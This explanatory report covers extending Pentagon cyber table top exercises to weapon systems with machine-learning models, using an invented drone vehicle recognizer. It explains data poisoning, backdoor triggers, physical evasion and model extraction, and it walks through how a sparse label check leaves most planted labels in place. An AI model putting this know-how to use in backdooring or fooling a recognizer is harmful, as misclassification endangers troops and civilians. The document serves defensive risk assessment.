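# Cyber table top exercises for weapon systems that use machine learning

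## The cyber table top and the machine-learning systems it now has to cover

A cyber table top (CTT) is a discussion exercise that the US Defense Department uses to find out which cyberattacks could keep a military system from doing its job. The system's operators, maintainers and builders meet with specialists who break into such systems. The specialists describe attacks, and the others work out what each attack would do to the mission, all without touching the system itself. Afterwards, a smaller group scores every attack for feasibility and harm, and recommends which risks the program should fix, test, accept or study further. The "system under analysis" can be a whole aircraft, one subsystem, or several systems that share a mission.

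The cyber table top (CTT) was developed around networks, software and hardware. Some weapon systems now also contain machine-learning models, which learn their behavior from examples, giving attackers new places to interfere. How well a CTT addresses this depends on how the exercise works.

### Why the department wanted it

The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), the current manual for the method, opens by arguing that a program that discovers a vulnerability late has to pay for a redesign, field a vulnerable system, or both. (Department of War is the Defense Department's newer name. Officials added it to the guide in March 2026, but many of the underlying instructions still use the old name.) A cyber table top (CTT) is a discussion and needs no hardware or finished design, so a program can hold one years before it has anything to test. Where documents do not exist yet, the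 planners write down assumptions or use a surrogate design.

The other problem was that vulnerability scanners produced too much information of the wrong kind. A scanner compares a system's software with a list of known flaws and reports the matches, of which there can be a very large number. It doesn't take the mission into account, so it may list a flaw that could ground an aircraft next to one that would only inconvenience a clerk. *Using the Cyber Table Top (CTT) Process*, a talk by Premore, an engineer from the contractor Lockheed Martin, describes defense customers who were overwhelmed by the number of findings and could not afford to fix everything.

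Checklists have a similar gap. Under the department's Risk Management Framework, officials authorize a system to operate by working through a catalog of security controls. A Pentagon briefing that NDIA (2021) published calls the framework "necessary, but not sufficient". A system can satisfy its controls and still fail its mission because of an attack that nobody anticipated. The department's own example is USB flash drives, which programs had not considered a threat until they came up in early CTTs.

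It is harder to say how often the exercises find something that other methods would have missed. Premore, who uses and promotes the method, reports that CTTs have identified threats that later seriously damaged other systems, but does not name any of them in the abstract of the talk. The Department of War, which also uses and promotes the method, describes it as cheaper than its alternatives and "highly effective" at deciding what to test, but publishes no figures in the guide.

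### From a Navy test department to department-wide policy

The Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Guidebook* (2018) credits the invention of the cyber table top (CTT) to a test department of the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft. The department worked with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test facilities, and with the National Cyber Range, where teams can safely attack replicas of systems. Premore dates its start to 2014. That is consistent with a 2016 test-conference briefing, published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), which lists the CTT among its lessons learned as an effective way to prioritize risks for testing.

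The method then spread beyond the Navy. In 2016 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, surveyed organizations that do cyber testing during development. *Closing Gaps in Cybersecurity Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Ambroso, 2017) reports that advancing CTT practice became one of several responses to the gaps the institute found. The first department-wide guidebook followed on July 2, 2018. The institute helped refine the second edition, dated September 2021, according to *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (DTE&A, 2021), an announcement from the Pentagon office responsible for developmental testing. Version 3.0, dated October 2025, aligned the guide with a forthcoming manual on cyber testing. Version 3.1, dated March 5, 2026, mostly updated names and references.

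In 2018 the department's testing guidebook defined and promoted "mission-based cyber risk assessments", the wider class to which the CTT belongs, but the instructions behind it told programs only in general terms to evaluate cyber risk. Today DoD Instruction 5000.89, the department's policy on testing and evaluation, requires such assessments. DoW Manual 5000.103, dated February 25, 2026, sets their minimum content and extends them to every system in the department, including prototypes and equipment that has long been in service. A program that adds a machine-learning model to a twenty-year-old aircraft therefore has the same duty to carry out an assessment as a program designing a new aircraft.

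The duty is to carry out an assessment, and the CTT is one approved way to do it. The manual also expects three inputs that the CTT process has no steps for producing:

- a criticality analysis, which traces the mission down to the components it cannot do without
- a characterization of the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could enter the system, affect it or take data out
- a threat assessment

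The program's engineers and its cyber working group, the standing team that plans cyber testing, have to bring these to the exercise. If nobody has listed the model's training data as something the mission depends on, the exercise starts without it.

### Three teams and four steps

A control team plans the exercise, runs it, analyzes the results and reports them. An operational team carries out an imaginary mission, standing in for the system's users, maintainers, defenders and engineers. An opposing force team of cyber specialists proposes attacks on that mission. One person may serve on more than one team.

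The guide illustrates the division of labor with an invented case. A unit flies two surveillance drones in rotation for 24 hours over a terrorist training camp, Mordor, to try to film a leader, Sauron. The opposing force has to keep the unit from getting useful video of him.

Exercise preparation is the first step. The control team decides which systems are in scope (here the drones, the ground station, a portable terminal and the landing system). The operational lead writes the mission, and the opposing force lead then writes a counter-mission. Both sides gather technical documents, and the control team drafts two scales from 1 to 5, one for an attack's likelihood and one for its impact on the mission.

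In the second step, exercise execution, everyone meets. After briefings and separate team sessions, the opposing force presents its attacks one at a time, each for up to about 20 minutes. The Department of War tells presenters to open with phrases such as "what if", and it wants the operators to point out weaknesses that the attackers have missed, so the teams work together rather than trade moves and countermoves. An attack has to be plausible given the documents, but nobody needs to have shown that it works.

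The third step is post-exercise analysis, which the department considers the most important. A smaller group turns several days of notes into a spreadsheet, debates the scores in working meetings, and plots each attack on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against impact. The grid follows a risk assessment guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the last step, reporting, the control team sets priorities and gives the engineers a detailed briefing and the leadership a summary.

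The department expects a representative set of plausible attacks, not a complete list. The likelihood score normally measures whether an attack could work, without considering whether an enemy intends to carry it out. This helps with attacks on machine learning, because a participant can propose one without intelligence showing that an adversary has ever tried it on a weapon.

### The kill chain and the table that records it

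The opposing force builds its attacks along a "kill chain", a sequence of stages that an attacker goes through. One of the guide's sample recommendations is to test whether malware on a maintenance laptop could alter the surveillance data stored aboard the drone. Laid out along the chain, such an attack might go like this:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the drone and its upkeep, mostly from public sources, and prepares the malware, perhaps rehearsing on a private copy of the system.
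2. Access: the malware gets onto the laptop.
3. Pivot: it moves from the laptop to the drone's onboard computer when a technician connects the two.
4. Command and control: the attacker opens a two-way channel to the malware and can steer it.
5. Effects: the malware changes the stored data, and the unit passes false intelligence to allied forces.
6. Exfiltration: the attacker may also, or instead, send data out. The department counts this as a mission effect too, one that often does its damage later or to another system.

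The analysis table is the spreadsheet that records all this. Each row covers one attack and has an identifier such as M2A1V2, which means the second variant of the first attack in the opposing force's second mission. The opposing force's columns come first and list the attack's goal, method, assumptions, point in the mission timeline and expected result for the system. The operational team's columns describe how that result would harm the mission. The middle columns contain the likelihood scores and the reasoning behind them. The columns on the right list the mitigations (in place, planned or only considered), the recommendations and any open questions.

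Access, pivot and command-and-control methods usually sit on a separate tab from effects. They have their own likelihoods and mitigations but no mission impact, because malware on a laptop, for example, does not degrade the video until the attacker uses it to cause an effect. The separation also saves work, since one access method may serve a dozen effects, and a single fix at the laptop may make all of them harder to achieve. An optional column lets analysts adjust the likelihood of an effect for the difficulty of the access it depends on. Without that adjustment, a severe effect that requires a nearly impossible break-in could look more urgent than it is.

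### What a machine-learning model adds

None of the systems in the guide's drone example uses machine learning, so suppose the drone also carried a model that finds vehicles in the video and labels each one as a car, a truck or a tank. This invented model, called the example recognizer, is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary.

No programmer writes rules for what a tank looks like. Engineers collect many images, and people mark the vehicles and name them. These labeled images are the training data. During training, a computer runs the model on an image, compares the model's answer with the human label, and slightly adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model so that the answer comes out closer next time. After very many repetitions the numbers settle. They are the model's weights, and they hold nearly everything it has learned. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that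 make the average error on $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output, and $L$ measures how wrong that output is. The training pipeline is the whole process of collecting and labeling data, then training, checking and delivering the model. Much of it may run at contractors' sites, far from the aircraft.

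Inference is the use of the finished model on new images. For each vehicle, the example recognizer gives a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.93". The score tends to be higher when the model is right, but a wrong label can also get a high score. Unless someone has checked the scores against real results, 0.93 can't be taken to mean a 93 percent chance that the label is right. The score matters in practice because operators or other software may ignore anything below a set threshold.

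Retraining means running the training process again, usually with newer data. It produces new weights and so, to some degree, a new model, even if the surrounding code has not changed. Test results from the old weights do not necessarily apply to the new ones.

NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2 (latest edition 2025), classifies attacks on such systems by criteria that include the attacker's goal and the stage of the model's life at which the attacker acts. Three of its categories bear most directly on weapons, and the formula shows where each one takes effect.

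In data poisoning, the attacker acts during training. The attacker changes some of the images $x_i$ or labels $y_i$, or adds new ones, so that the engineers' own training process produces bad weights. The model may become less accurate. It may also acquire a backdoor, a wrong behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the picture, so the model passes ordinary checks.

Evasion happens after training. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and alters the input $x$ so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the research literature, the attacker often changes an image so slightly that a person would not notice. Against the example recognizer, the attacker could paint a pattern on a truck.

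Model extraction also targets a finished model, but the attacker wants to obtain the model itself. NIST classifies it as a privacy attack in which someone who can submit inputs and see the outputs collects enough pairs of $x$ and $f_\theta(x)$ to work out the weights or train an imitation. For a weapon, the term must also cover copying the weights directly from storage, which an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to do.

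### Where the method and the model do not fit

The terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in the text of the 2026 guide, including its five appendices, glossary, acronym list and references.

One could argue that this does not matter, because the guide names few technologies of any kind, the department encourages users to tailor the process, and several of the guide's categories could include attacks on a model. Its sample objectives for the opposing force include deceiving the system and degrading its sensors. Its description of the attack surface includes supply chains and development environments, where poisoning would happen. An experienced opposing force lead who knows machine learning could run all three attacks through the existing process.

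That answer holds for the framework but much less for the prompts that fill it. The Department of War lists eighteen sample questions for attackers to put to a system's engineers. They cover topics such as operating systems, open ports, patches, cloud services and USB ports, but none is about the data the software learned from. The catalogs that the guide recommends to the opposing force describe software flaws and the known habits of hackers. MITRE, the nonprofit behind several of them, also keeps a catalog of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, but the guide's references don't include it. A team that follows the guide closely, with no machine-learning specialist in the room, will probably look for ways into the computer that runs the example recognizer. It may well find some, but it has little reason to check whether a stranger could have planted pictures in the training set.

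The kill chain is similarly biased toward attackers who get into a system and move through it. Someone who poisons a model may never come near the drone, because the poisoned weights arrive through the normal update, which the program's own engineers have approved. A patient observer may learn a good deal about a model just from how the system reacts. The painted truck fits the kill chain least well. It needs no access, pivot or command channel, so it would appear on the effects tab with no corresponding entry on the other tab. It may not even count as a cyberattack, because the guide's glossary defines a cyberspace attack as an action "taken in and through cyberspace", and painting a truck happens outside cyberspace. A control team that wants to include such attacks has to put them in scope explicitly during preparation.

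## What the planners must find out about the model and its data

Preparation usually takes 30 to 60 days, and longer when documents are missing. The planners rely on other people to write the most important documents. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a web page on cyber testing from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, describes six planning activities that programs repeat. One of them, the risk assessment, uses the results of the other five, which include the criticality analysis, the attack surface characterization and the threat assessment. Engineers, testers and intelligence staff may have finished these three before the system had a model in it. The control team has to review all three before the exercise can begin, and that review is its best chance to notice if the model is missing from them.

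The table top guide does not mention machine learning, but the policy behind it does. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), has an entry for AI in its list of attack surface elements. Programs are to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. The working group must use this list when it characterizes the attack surface, and the risk assessment must explore the elements on it, so a program cannot leave a model out of the assessment. The entry does not name evasion, and it is unclear whether "altered analytics" includes evasion attacks such as painting a truck so that the model misclassifies it.

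### Setting up the example

The guide's drone unit provides most of the setting. Each drone spends up to six hours over the camp at 20,000 feet, so the 24-hour watch takes at least four flights. The unit has at most five hours to service a drone between flights. It owns four drones, but two are out of action, and a drone that breaks down needs 18 hours to return. The camp has lookouts on site and in villages along the route. The Department of War also specifies that the operators "have full trust in the system and data links", which will matter once they receive suggestions from a model.

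The guide's unit only watches. The example adds a strike crew and the onboard recognizer from the previous section. Both are inventions, and so is every detail in this list:

- The training set has 100,000 images. Of these, 60,000 are frames from the unit's earlier flights, 30,000 come from a public collection of aerial photographs, and the contractor made 10,000 with graphics software.
- A subcontractor's staff mark and name the vehicles. A second person checks one image in twenty.
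- The contractor did not start from nothing. It downloaded a pretrained model, one that somebody else had already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on vehicles.
- The contractor retrains the recognizer every 90 days. It adds frames from recent flights, including those where an operator corrected a label.
- The contractor puts a digital signature on the finished weights. A technician loads them from a maintenance laptop between flights, and the drone checks the signature when it starts up. The file is not encrypted.
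- The contractor also runs a test service on the ground. Its engineers and one allied unit can submit images and see the label and score for each vehicle.
- In flight, the recognizer nominates to the strike crew any vehicle that it labels as a truck or a tank with a score of at least 0.80. The crew sees a still picture, the label, the score and the position, and must check the live video before acting. Cars and low-scoring vehicles do not appear on the crew's list.

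The signature shows only that the file has not changed since the contractor signed it, so a contractor can sign poisoned weights without knowing it.

### Tracing the mission back to the training data

The criticality analysis must cover every asset that supports a critical mission task "directly or indirectly" (Department of War guide). The guide gives a controller and a database as examples.

For the unit with the recognizer, one critical task is to give the strike crew a correct list of military vehicles. This task depends on the camera, the onboard computer, the image-processing software, the data link and the crew's display. Because the software uses a model, the analysis also has to cover the model's weights, the images, labels, pretrained model and training code used to produce them, and the test used to approve the result. An engineer used to ordinary software might list only "image-processing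 software" and leave these out.

The drone needs none of those things in flight, and its recognizer would still work if the contractor's training computers were destroyed. The analysis should find what the department calls "mission-relevant terrain in cyberspace", meaning the technical parts of a system "required for the function of a critical asset". A strict reading could exclude the training set, but the definition also allows for terrain outside the department's own networks, and the guide counts indirect support.

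A more useful test is whether tampering with an asset would change what the weapon does on a mission. Altered training labels would change it, starting with the next retraining. Recording that delay next to the asset helps, because training computers whose failure is unimportant can still be critical if someone tampers with them.

The analysis should also distinguish the ways the recognizer can fail. If it stops, the crew notices and goes back to watching video. If it misses a truck, the crew sees nothing unusual. If it labels a civilian car as a truck, the car goes on the nomination list. An entry such as "loss of recognizer" covers only the first of these, which is the mildest. The manual also lists the incident response plan among the minimum inputs to a risk assessment. For this system, the plan should explain how the unit would go back to older weights or fly with the recognizer switched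 off.

### The wheel of access and the training pipeline

The Department of War requires the working group to characterize the attack surface by identifying "all forms of communication, network connectivity, software, hardware, supply chain, and human interaction" and drawing a diagram of the result. The table top guide includes an aid called the wheel of access, from the department's cyber testing guidebook, which shows some of the more common paths into a system. The opposing force uses it to come up with ideas, but it is not a complete list.

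Since the guide counts supply chains and development environments as attack surface, a training pipeline belongs on the wheel in principle. In practice, "supply chain" is too broad a prompt to make anyone think of a mislabeled photograph. For the example recognizer, the wheel would need entry points more like these:

- the public photograph collection, if strangers can contribute to it
- the ground under the drones, since vehicles that people park there may end up in the next training set
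- the labeling tool and the labelers' accounts
- the website that supplied the pretrained model
- the contractor's training computers, and the test images it uses to approve new weights
- the signing key and the maintenance laptop
- the operators' corrections, which go back to the contractor as training data
- the test service, and any stored copy of the weights, including the one on a crashed drone
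- the camera's view during the mission

Several of these involve no break-in. For example, the camp's lookouts may know when a drone is overhead, and someone can then park a truck in the open.

The scope of the exercise can again exclude the pipeline. The guide warns that it may not be feasible to explore interfaces beyond the system's authorization boundary, the line around the equipment that an official has approved to operate. The contractor's computers probably lie outside that boundary, in which case the control team may leave them out but has to explain its assumptions about them. In the guide's example, the planners assume that all satellite communications are fully operational. A similar assumption that the training data are sound would exclude poisoning from the exercise before anyone had discussed it. If the team has to make that assumption, the final report should repeat it where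 leaders will see it.

The contract also limits what the planners can find out. The manual's list of contractor deliverables includes data about their development environments, software pipelines and supply chains, as well as digital models of the system. It does not explicitly include training sets or weights. A program that wants to inspect these should write them into the contract, preferably before signing it.

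### What the threat assessment has to settle

The manual calls for intelligence on an adversary's capability, opportunity and intent. The analysts who provide it may know little about the system, so the Department of War guide advises planners to describe the system's technology, architecture and mission when they request intelligence. The description of the technology covers hardware, software, manufacturers and versions. Planners should make requests early, because a question about a particular platform usually requires the intelligence agency to open a new task.

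Planners who ask analysts only about the recognizer's onboard computer will learn only about threats to that computer. To learn about threats to the model, they also have to name the pretrained model, the public photograph collection, the contractor and the labeling subcontractor. Analysts can then look for signs that someone has taken an interest in any of them.

If the answer still has little detail, the guide allows planners to assume an attacker. Its sample wording describes a highly capable adversary with a nation-state's resources, "basic system knowledge" and access to the supply chain. For a model, "basic system knowledge" is too vague to be useful. An attacker who has the weights can calculate directly which pattern on a truck will mislead the recognizer. One who knows only which pretrained model the contractor started from can build an imitation, design a pattern that misleads it,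 and hope the pattern also works on the recognizer. Someone with neither, and with no way to submit images, has to guess. Planners could give these attackers very different likelihood scores, so they should settle whether the assumed attacker has the weights, knows the pretrained model, or can query the recognizer and see the scores it returns.

The choice also affects which documents the opposing force gets to read, because the department wants them to match what the imitated enemy could plausibly obtain. If that enemy has recovered a crashed drone, the opposing force should get the details of the weights file.

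### Additions to the system briefing

Before the exercise, an expert on each system in scope prepares a briefing. Under the guide, it must cover at least the system's mission and functions, its diagrams and dataflows, and its connections, ports and protocols. It must also list software and hardware with version numbers, external dependencies, maintenance procedures, protections, and known vulnerabilities that the program does not plan to fix. The briefing must describe both the current system and the planned one.

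Most facts about a model could fit under one of these headings. An engineer who knows that the training data matter could mention them under dependencies, but the briefing includes no instruction to do so. The table below shows what to add and where. Items marked "proposal" are suggestions made for this example and have no official standing. The manual supports the others, at least in general terms.

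| Existing item in the briefing | What to add for a model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| External data and services | Where each part of the training data came from, who labeled it and who checked the labels | Department of War manual, for poisoning; the labeling details are a proposal |
| Software and versions | The pretrained model's name, source and version, and which training set produced the current weights | Proposal |
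| Dataflows | Any route by which mission video or operators' corrections return to training | Proposal |
| System protections | Where every copy of the weights is, who signs them, what checks the signature and whether the file is encrypted | Department of War manual, for tampering with parameters and for extraction |
| Program interfaces | Who can submit inputs, how many, and whether they see scores or only labels | Department of War manual, for extraction |
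| Update frequency | How often the model is due for retraining, who approves new weights and which tests they repeat | Proposal |
| How operators use the system | What the display shows, what it hides, and what operators do when they disagree with the model | Proposal |
| Known vulnerabilities | Conditions in which the model is known to make more mistakes | Department of War manual, for using earlier test results |

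The last row needs no new security work. The manual tells planners to use earlier test results, including those from tests unrelated to cyberattacks. For example, the contractor's ordinary accuracy tests might show that the recognizer often mistakes trucks under camouflage nets for cars. An attacker could exploit that error, so the opposing force should know about it.

The update row raises the policy question of whether retraining requires a new exercise. The manual calls for reassessing cyber risk after recurring software releases and after changes to components or to the development environment, but it does not list retraining. Treating new weights as only data because the surrounding code stays the same would be a poor reading, since new weights can change which vehicles reach the strike crew. However, the recognizer gets new weights about four times a year, and a full exercise each time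 is hardly realistic. The program should decide in advance which changes call for a new exercise. A new source of images or a new pretrained model might, while a routine retraining might need only a short review. The guide describes one-day "mini" table tops for quick assessments, which could be used for changes that need more than a short review but less than a full exercise.

If preparation time is short, the origin of the data and the operator's display are probably the additions to insist on. A good opposing force will ask about file storage and interfaces anyway, but it has less reason to ask who labeled the pictures or what the crew sees when the model misses something.

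### What the department's other guidance covers

The guide refers planners to the department's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, version 3.1, for most of the work that precedes a table top. One appendix covers how to choose and conduct a risk assessment. Others cover cyber threat assessments and sample contract language. A restricted appendix covers specialized equipment, and the guide's examples of it include control systems and embedded real-time operating systems but not machine-learning models.

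CSIAC's *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025), a presentation on version 3 of the guidebook, outlines chapters on preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting tests, followed by one on process challenges and digital engineering. AI does not appear in the chapter headings. In the accompanying webinar of the same title, Standard (2025) illustrates the process with a hypothetical "Emergency Enterprise System". The same general method applies to a weapon. Planners use the threat, the attack surface, the critical functions and the risk assessment to decide what to test, but they have to work out for themselves how to apply the method to a training pipeline.

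The department covers cybersecurity risk in AI systems in a separate document, the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which DoD (2025) issued as version 2 on July 14, 2025. The DoW CIO, the department's chief information officer, lists it in an online library under the department's new name. The tailoring guide belongs to the Risk Management Framework, the department's authorization process, and the table top guide does not refer to it.

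The two processes connect at one point, the authorization team's plan of action and milestones, which is a running list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The manual requires a risk assessment to use this plan if one is available. If the authorization team has recorded that the recognizer's weights are unencrypted, for example, the opposing force should have that entry before it plans its attacks. The control team should ask for the list and check whether it covers the model, since an authorization for the drone's onboard computer may not cover the model running on it.

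### Two catalogs of attacks, and a library that uses one

The guide recommends that the opposing force use ATT&CK, a catalog of hacker behavior that MITRE maintains, based on observed attacks. The catalog is organized by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as getting into a network. Under each tactic are techniques, the ways of achieving it.

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It has the same structure and reuses many of ATT&CK's tactics, but adds tactics for gaining access to a model and for preparing an attack on it. Its evidence is more mixed than ATT&CK's because it includes demonstrations by researchers as well as real incidents. In one case study, a MITRE team fooled a commercial face identification service by placing a specially designed pattern in front of the camera. The team combined ordinary hacking steps, such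 as using a valid account, with steps aimed at the model.

ATLAS also covers the painted truck, which had no access step in the table top's kill chain. It lists access to the physical environment that a model's sensors observe as one technique for gaining access to the model. An opposing force can cite entries like this when operators complain that an attack is unrealistic. The guide advises responding to such complaints by insisting on techniques known from experience, intelligence or open sources, and ATLAS is an open source.

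The choice of catalog also matters after the exercise. The department is developing a library of past attacks so that programs do not have to reinvent them. One candidate is the Ontology for Attacks in Cyber Risk Assessments (OACRA), which is at an early stage and is available on the department's Secret-level network. A control team removes anything that would identify the system and submits its attacks using a template. Each attack must have a tactic and a technique from ATT&CK version 11.3, released in 2022.

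The table below shows how four attacks on the example recognizer would fare. The matches are judgments made for this example, not MITRE's own.

| Attack on the example recognizer | Nearest technique in ATT&CK 11.3 | Nearest technique in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels on the contractor's computers | Stored data manipulation | Poison training data |
| A stranger adds doctored pictures to the public collection | Supply chain compromise, loosely | Publish poisoned datasets |
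| The camp paints a pattern on a truck | None | Physical environment access, then evading the model |
| An outsider takes over the allied unit's account and copies the model through the test service | Valid accounts, for the login only | Exfiltration through the model's query interface |

The "defense evasion" tactic in ATT&CK 11.3 covers hiding from security tools and defenders on a network, so filing the painted truck under it would be a mistake. A newer version of ATT&CK would probably not help much, because MITRE keeps attacks on models in the separate catalog.

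If no tag matches an attack, the control team can leave the attack out of the library or give it the closest tag. If the team leaves it out, the next program cannot find it. The closest tag keeps the attack in the library but may hide what it was about. The copied model, for example, would look like an ordinary stolen password, and the obvious fix would be stronger passwords. Losing this information is especially harmful for machine learning, where many systems may share a pretrained model or a public dataset, so one program's finding could apply directly to another's.

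Besides OACRA, the guide recommends attack models built with D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defensive techniques, and the department has not yet settled on a central library. Until it does, the simplest remedy is for the control team to adapt its own analysis table, which the guide allows. The team can add a column for the ATLAS technique beside the nearest ATT&CK entry, and write "none" where no ATT&CK entry fits. The OACRA submission can then use the ATT&CK tag where there is one, and the program still has a searchable record of the attacks that the library could not accept.

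## Data poisoning in a table top

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data and never has to touch the finished model.

### What a model learns from bad examples

The training calculation treats a planted example like any other. If an attacker adds $m$ bad examples to $n$ honest ones, the computer minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)\right]$$

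where $\tilde{x}_j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ are the attacker's images and labels. The result depends on whether the bad examples have something in common.

Suppose someone at the labeling subcontractor labels random trucks as cars. Nothing in the pictures separates the mislabeled trucks from the others, so the model cannot fit both groups. It becomes less certain about trucks, and its accuracy falls. Now suppose the mislabeled trucks all have the same mark painted on the roof. The model can fit both groups by learning to label trucks with the mark as cars and all other trucks as trucks. This learned behavior is called a backdoor, and the mark is called its trigger.

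Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, call general degradation "sabotage" and class backdoors as "subversion", because the model itself then serves the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, since performance monitoring and ordinary benchmarks pick up the drop. A backdoor can pass the same checks. If a share $p$ of the test images contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

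$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on ordinary images and $A_{\text{trigger}}$ the accuracy on images with the trigger. When no test image shows a marked roof, $p$ is zero, and the model could be wrong about every marked truck without changing the result. Even with two marked trucks among 10,000 test vehicles, the score would fall by at most 0.02 percentage points.

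Checking every label would expose this attack, but some backdoors are planted by poisoning the training data without changing the labels. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of an expert committee's report for the US Air Force, describes such attacks. The committee calls it intractable to test a model against all possible triggers, and says researchers have developed ways to hide triggers from both people and machines.

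### Experiments on road signs, web pictures and text

The experiment closest to the example recognizer, and one of the oldest, is *BadNets* (2017). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector of US traffic signs on images that included stop signs with a small sticker, mislabeled as speed-limit signs. The detector did about as well as before on ordinary signs but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, including a real one near the researchers' office. When they retrained it to recognize Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and accuracy fell by 25 percent on average when the sticker was present.

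A vehicle recognizer is a similar kind of model, and a mark on a roof is a similar kind of trigger, so this is good evidence of what a backdoor could do. It is weaker evidence of how an attacker would insert one, because the researchers ran the training themselves. Their access was more like that of a dishonest contractor or the pretrained model's supplier than that of a stranger with a few pictures. The result with the Swedish signs suggests that a backdoor in the pretrained model could survive the contractor's further training on vehicles.

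*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could poison training data. Some very large image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who downloads the collection gets whatever those addresses hold on that day. Some of the addresses belong to lapsed domains that an outsider could buy. The paper estimates that $60 would have been enough in 2022 to poison 0.01 percent of either of two collections with hundreds of millions of images.

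For the example recognizer, this applies to the 30,000 public aerial photographs and the everyday photographs used to train the pretrained model, but not to the unit's own 60,000 frames or the 10,000 images that the contractor made with graphics software. A contractor can close this particular route by reviewing the public collection once, keeping a fixed copy and checking that the copy hasn't changed.

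Neither experiment established how much poison an attacker needs. Researchers had usually expressed the amount as a percentage of the training data, which implies that a larger dataset is harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

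Souly and colleagues needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents for every training set, although the largest set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. Banerjee and Aarne, who rely on the study, give the number as 250. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and how the poisoned data was spread through training. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

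The figure of 250 documents shouldn't go into an analysis table for a vehicle recognizer, because a small image model may behave quite differently. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger language models learned harmful behavior from a little poisoned data faster than smaller ones did, so a small recognizer might need more poison. Even so, clean data may not dilute the poison, so an engineer who argues that a few dozen bad pictures can't matter among 100,000 needs a test result to support that claim.

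A small dataset also helps the defender. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9 percent of the poison before training, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, but for a very large language model that is still only about 0.0003 percent of the training text. The same filter would be far more effective for the example recognizer. If 50 bad pictures were enough for a backdoor (an invented number), the attacker would have to supply 50,000, or half the dataset.

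The example's actual check is much weaker, because a second person looks at only one image in twenty. If an attacker changes 50 labels, the chance that the checker sees none of them is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent. The checker will probably see two or three. But if honest labelers get one image in a hundred wrong, the checker will also find about 50 ordinary mistakes. Two or three more would hardly stand out, and correcting them would leave more than 45 of the attacker's labels in place.

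This evidence is indirect. None of the three experiments used a military sensor, and the National Academies committee found that research on such attacks mostly uses benchmark datasets, which the committee considers inadequate for simulating operational attacks.

### The parts that fit the exercise

An opposing force in a table top would probably start with the labeling subcontractor. During reconnaissance, it would find out which firm labels the contractor's pictures. It would then gain access by tricking or bribing someone to get an employee's account.

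The method handles this part well. In its drone example, the Department of War lets the opposing force use social engineering, supply chain manipulation and insiders, who may act deliberately or by accident. The attackers may also start with prior access and some help from a nation-state. The sample wording covers only manipulation of "hardware and software", so the control team should add data to it.

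The guide suggests including subcontractors and experts in secure supply chains on the operational team, and tells planners to account for outside contractors in the scenario. Someone from the labeling firm could therefore attend and explain whether one person can change a label without approval and whether the labeling tool records the change. The likely mitigations, such as stronger logins and requiring a second person to approve changes, are ordinary ones that a cyber specialist can discuss without knowing anything about machine learning.

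The later stages of the kill chain fit this attack less well. The pivot to the drone is the contractor's normal delivery of new weights. The attacker has no two-way command channel, because a backdoor can't be steered or withdrawn once it is in the weights. The attacker can only decide when to show the trigger, by sending out a truck with a marked roof. The Department of War wants every exercise to include realistic pivot and command-and-control points, since testers can't derive useful test cases without them. For this attack, the opposing force can write "none" under command and control and list the places where data or weights change hands, which testers can then examine.

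### A mission timeline that starts too late

The guide's drone mission lasts about 25 hours, and its scenarios run from pre-mission planning to post-mission maintenance. For a poisoned recognizer, the dates might look like this:

- 120 days before the mission, the attacker changes the labels.
- 100 days before, the contractor closes the training set and starts retraining.
- 60 days before, the contractor signs the new weights, and technicians load them onto the drones.
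- Nine hours into the mission, a truck with a marked roof drives into the camp, and the recognizer labels it as a car.
- 30 days after the mission, the next set of weights arrives. The bad labels are still in the training set.

Only the truck's arrival falls within the 25-hour mission. The attacker's cyber work ended months earlier, so a team that works strictly from the mission timeline will consider only what an attacker can do in the wrong period. The unit's cyber defenders can't help much, because in the guide's scenario they monitor the ground station and the portable terminal during the flights, and nobody expects them to watch a labeling tool at another company.

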